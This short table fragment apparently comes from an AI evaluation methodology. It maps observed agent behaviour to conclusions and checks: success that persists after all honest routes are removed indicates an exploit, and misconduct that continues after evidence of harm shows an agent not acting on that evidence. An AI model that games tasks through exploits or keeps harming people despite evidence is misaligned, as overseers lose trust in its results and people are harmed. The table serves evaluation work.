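| Success survives the removal of every honest route | An exploit | Whether the tester found every honest route | Direct check |
| Misconduct continues after the agent receives evidence of harm | The agent does not reliably act on that evidence | What would stop it, and how it behaves in other kinds of work | AISI's replay |
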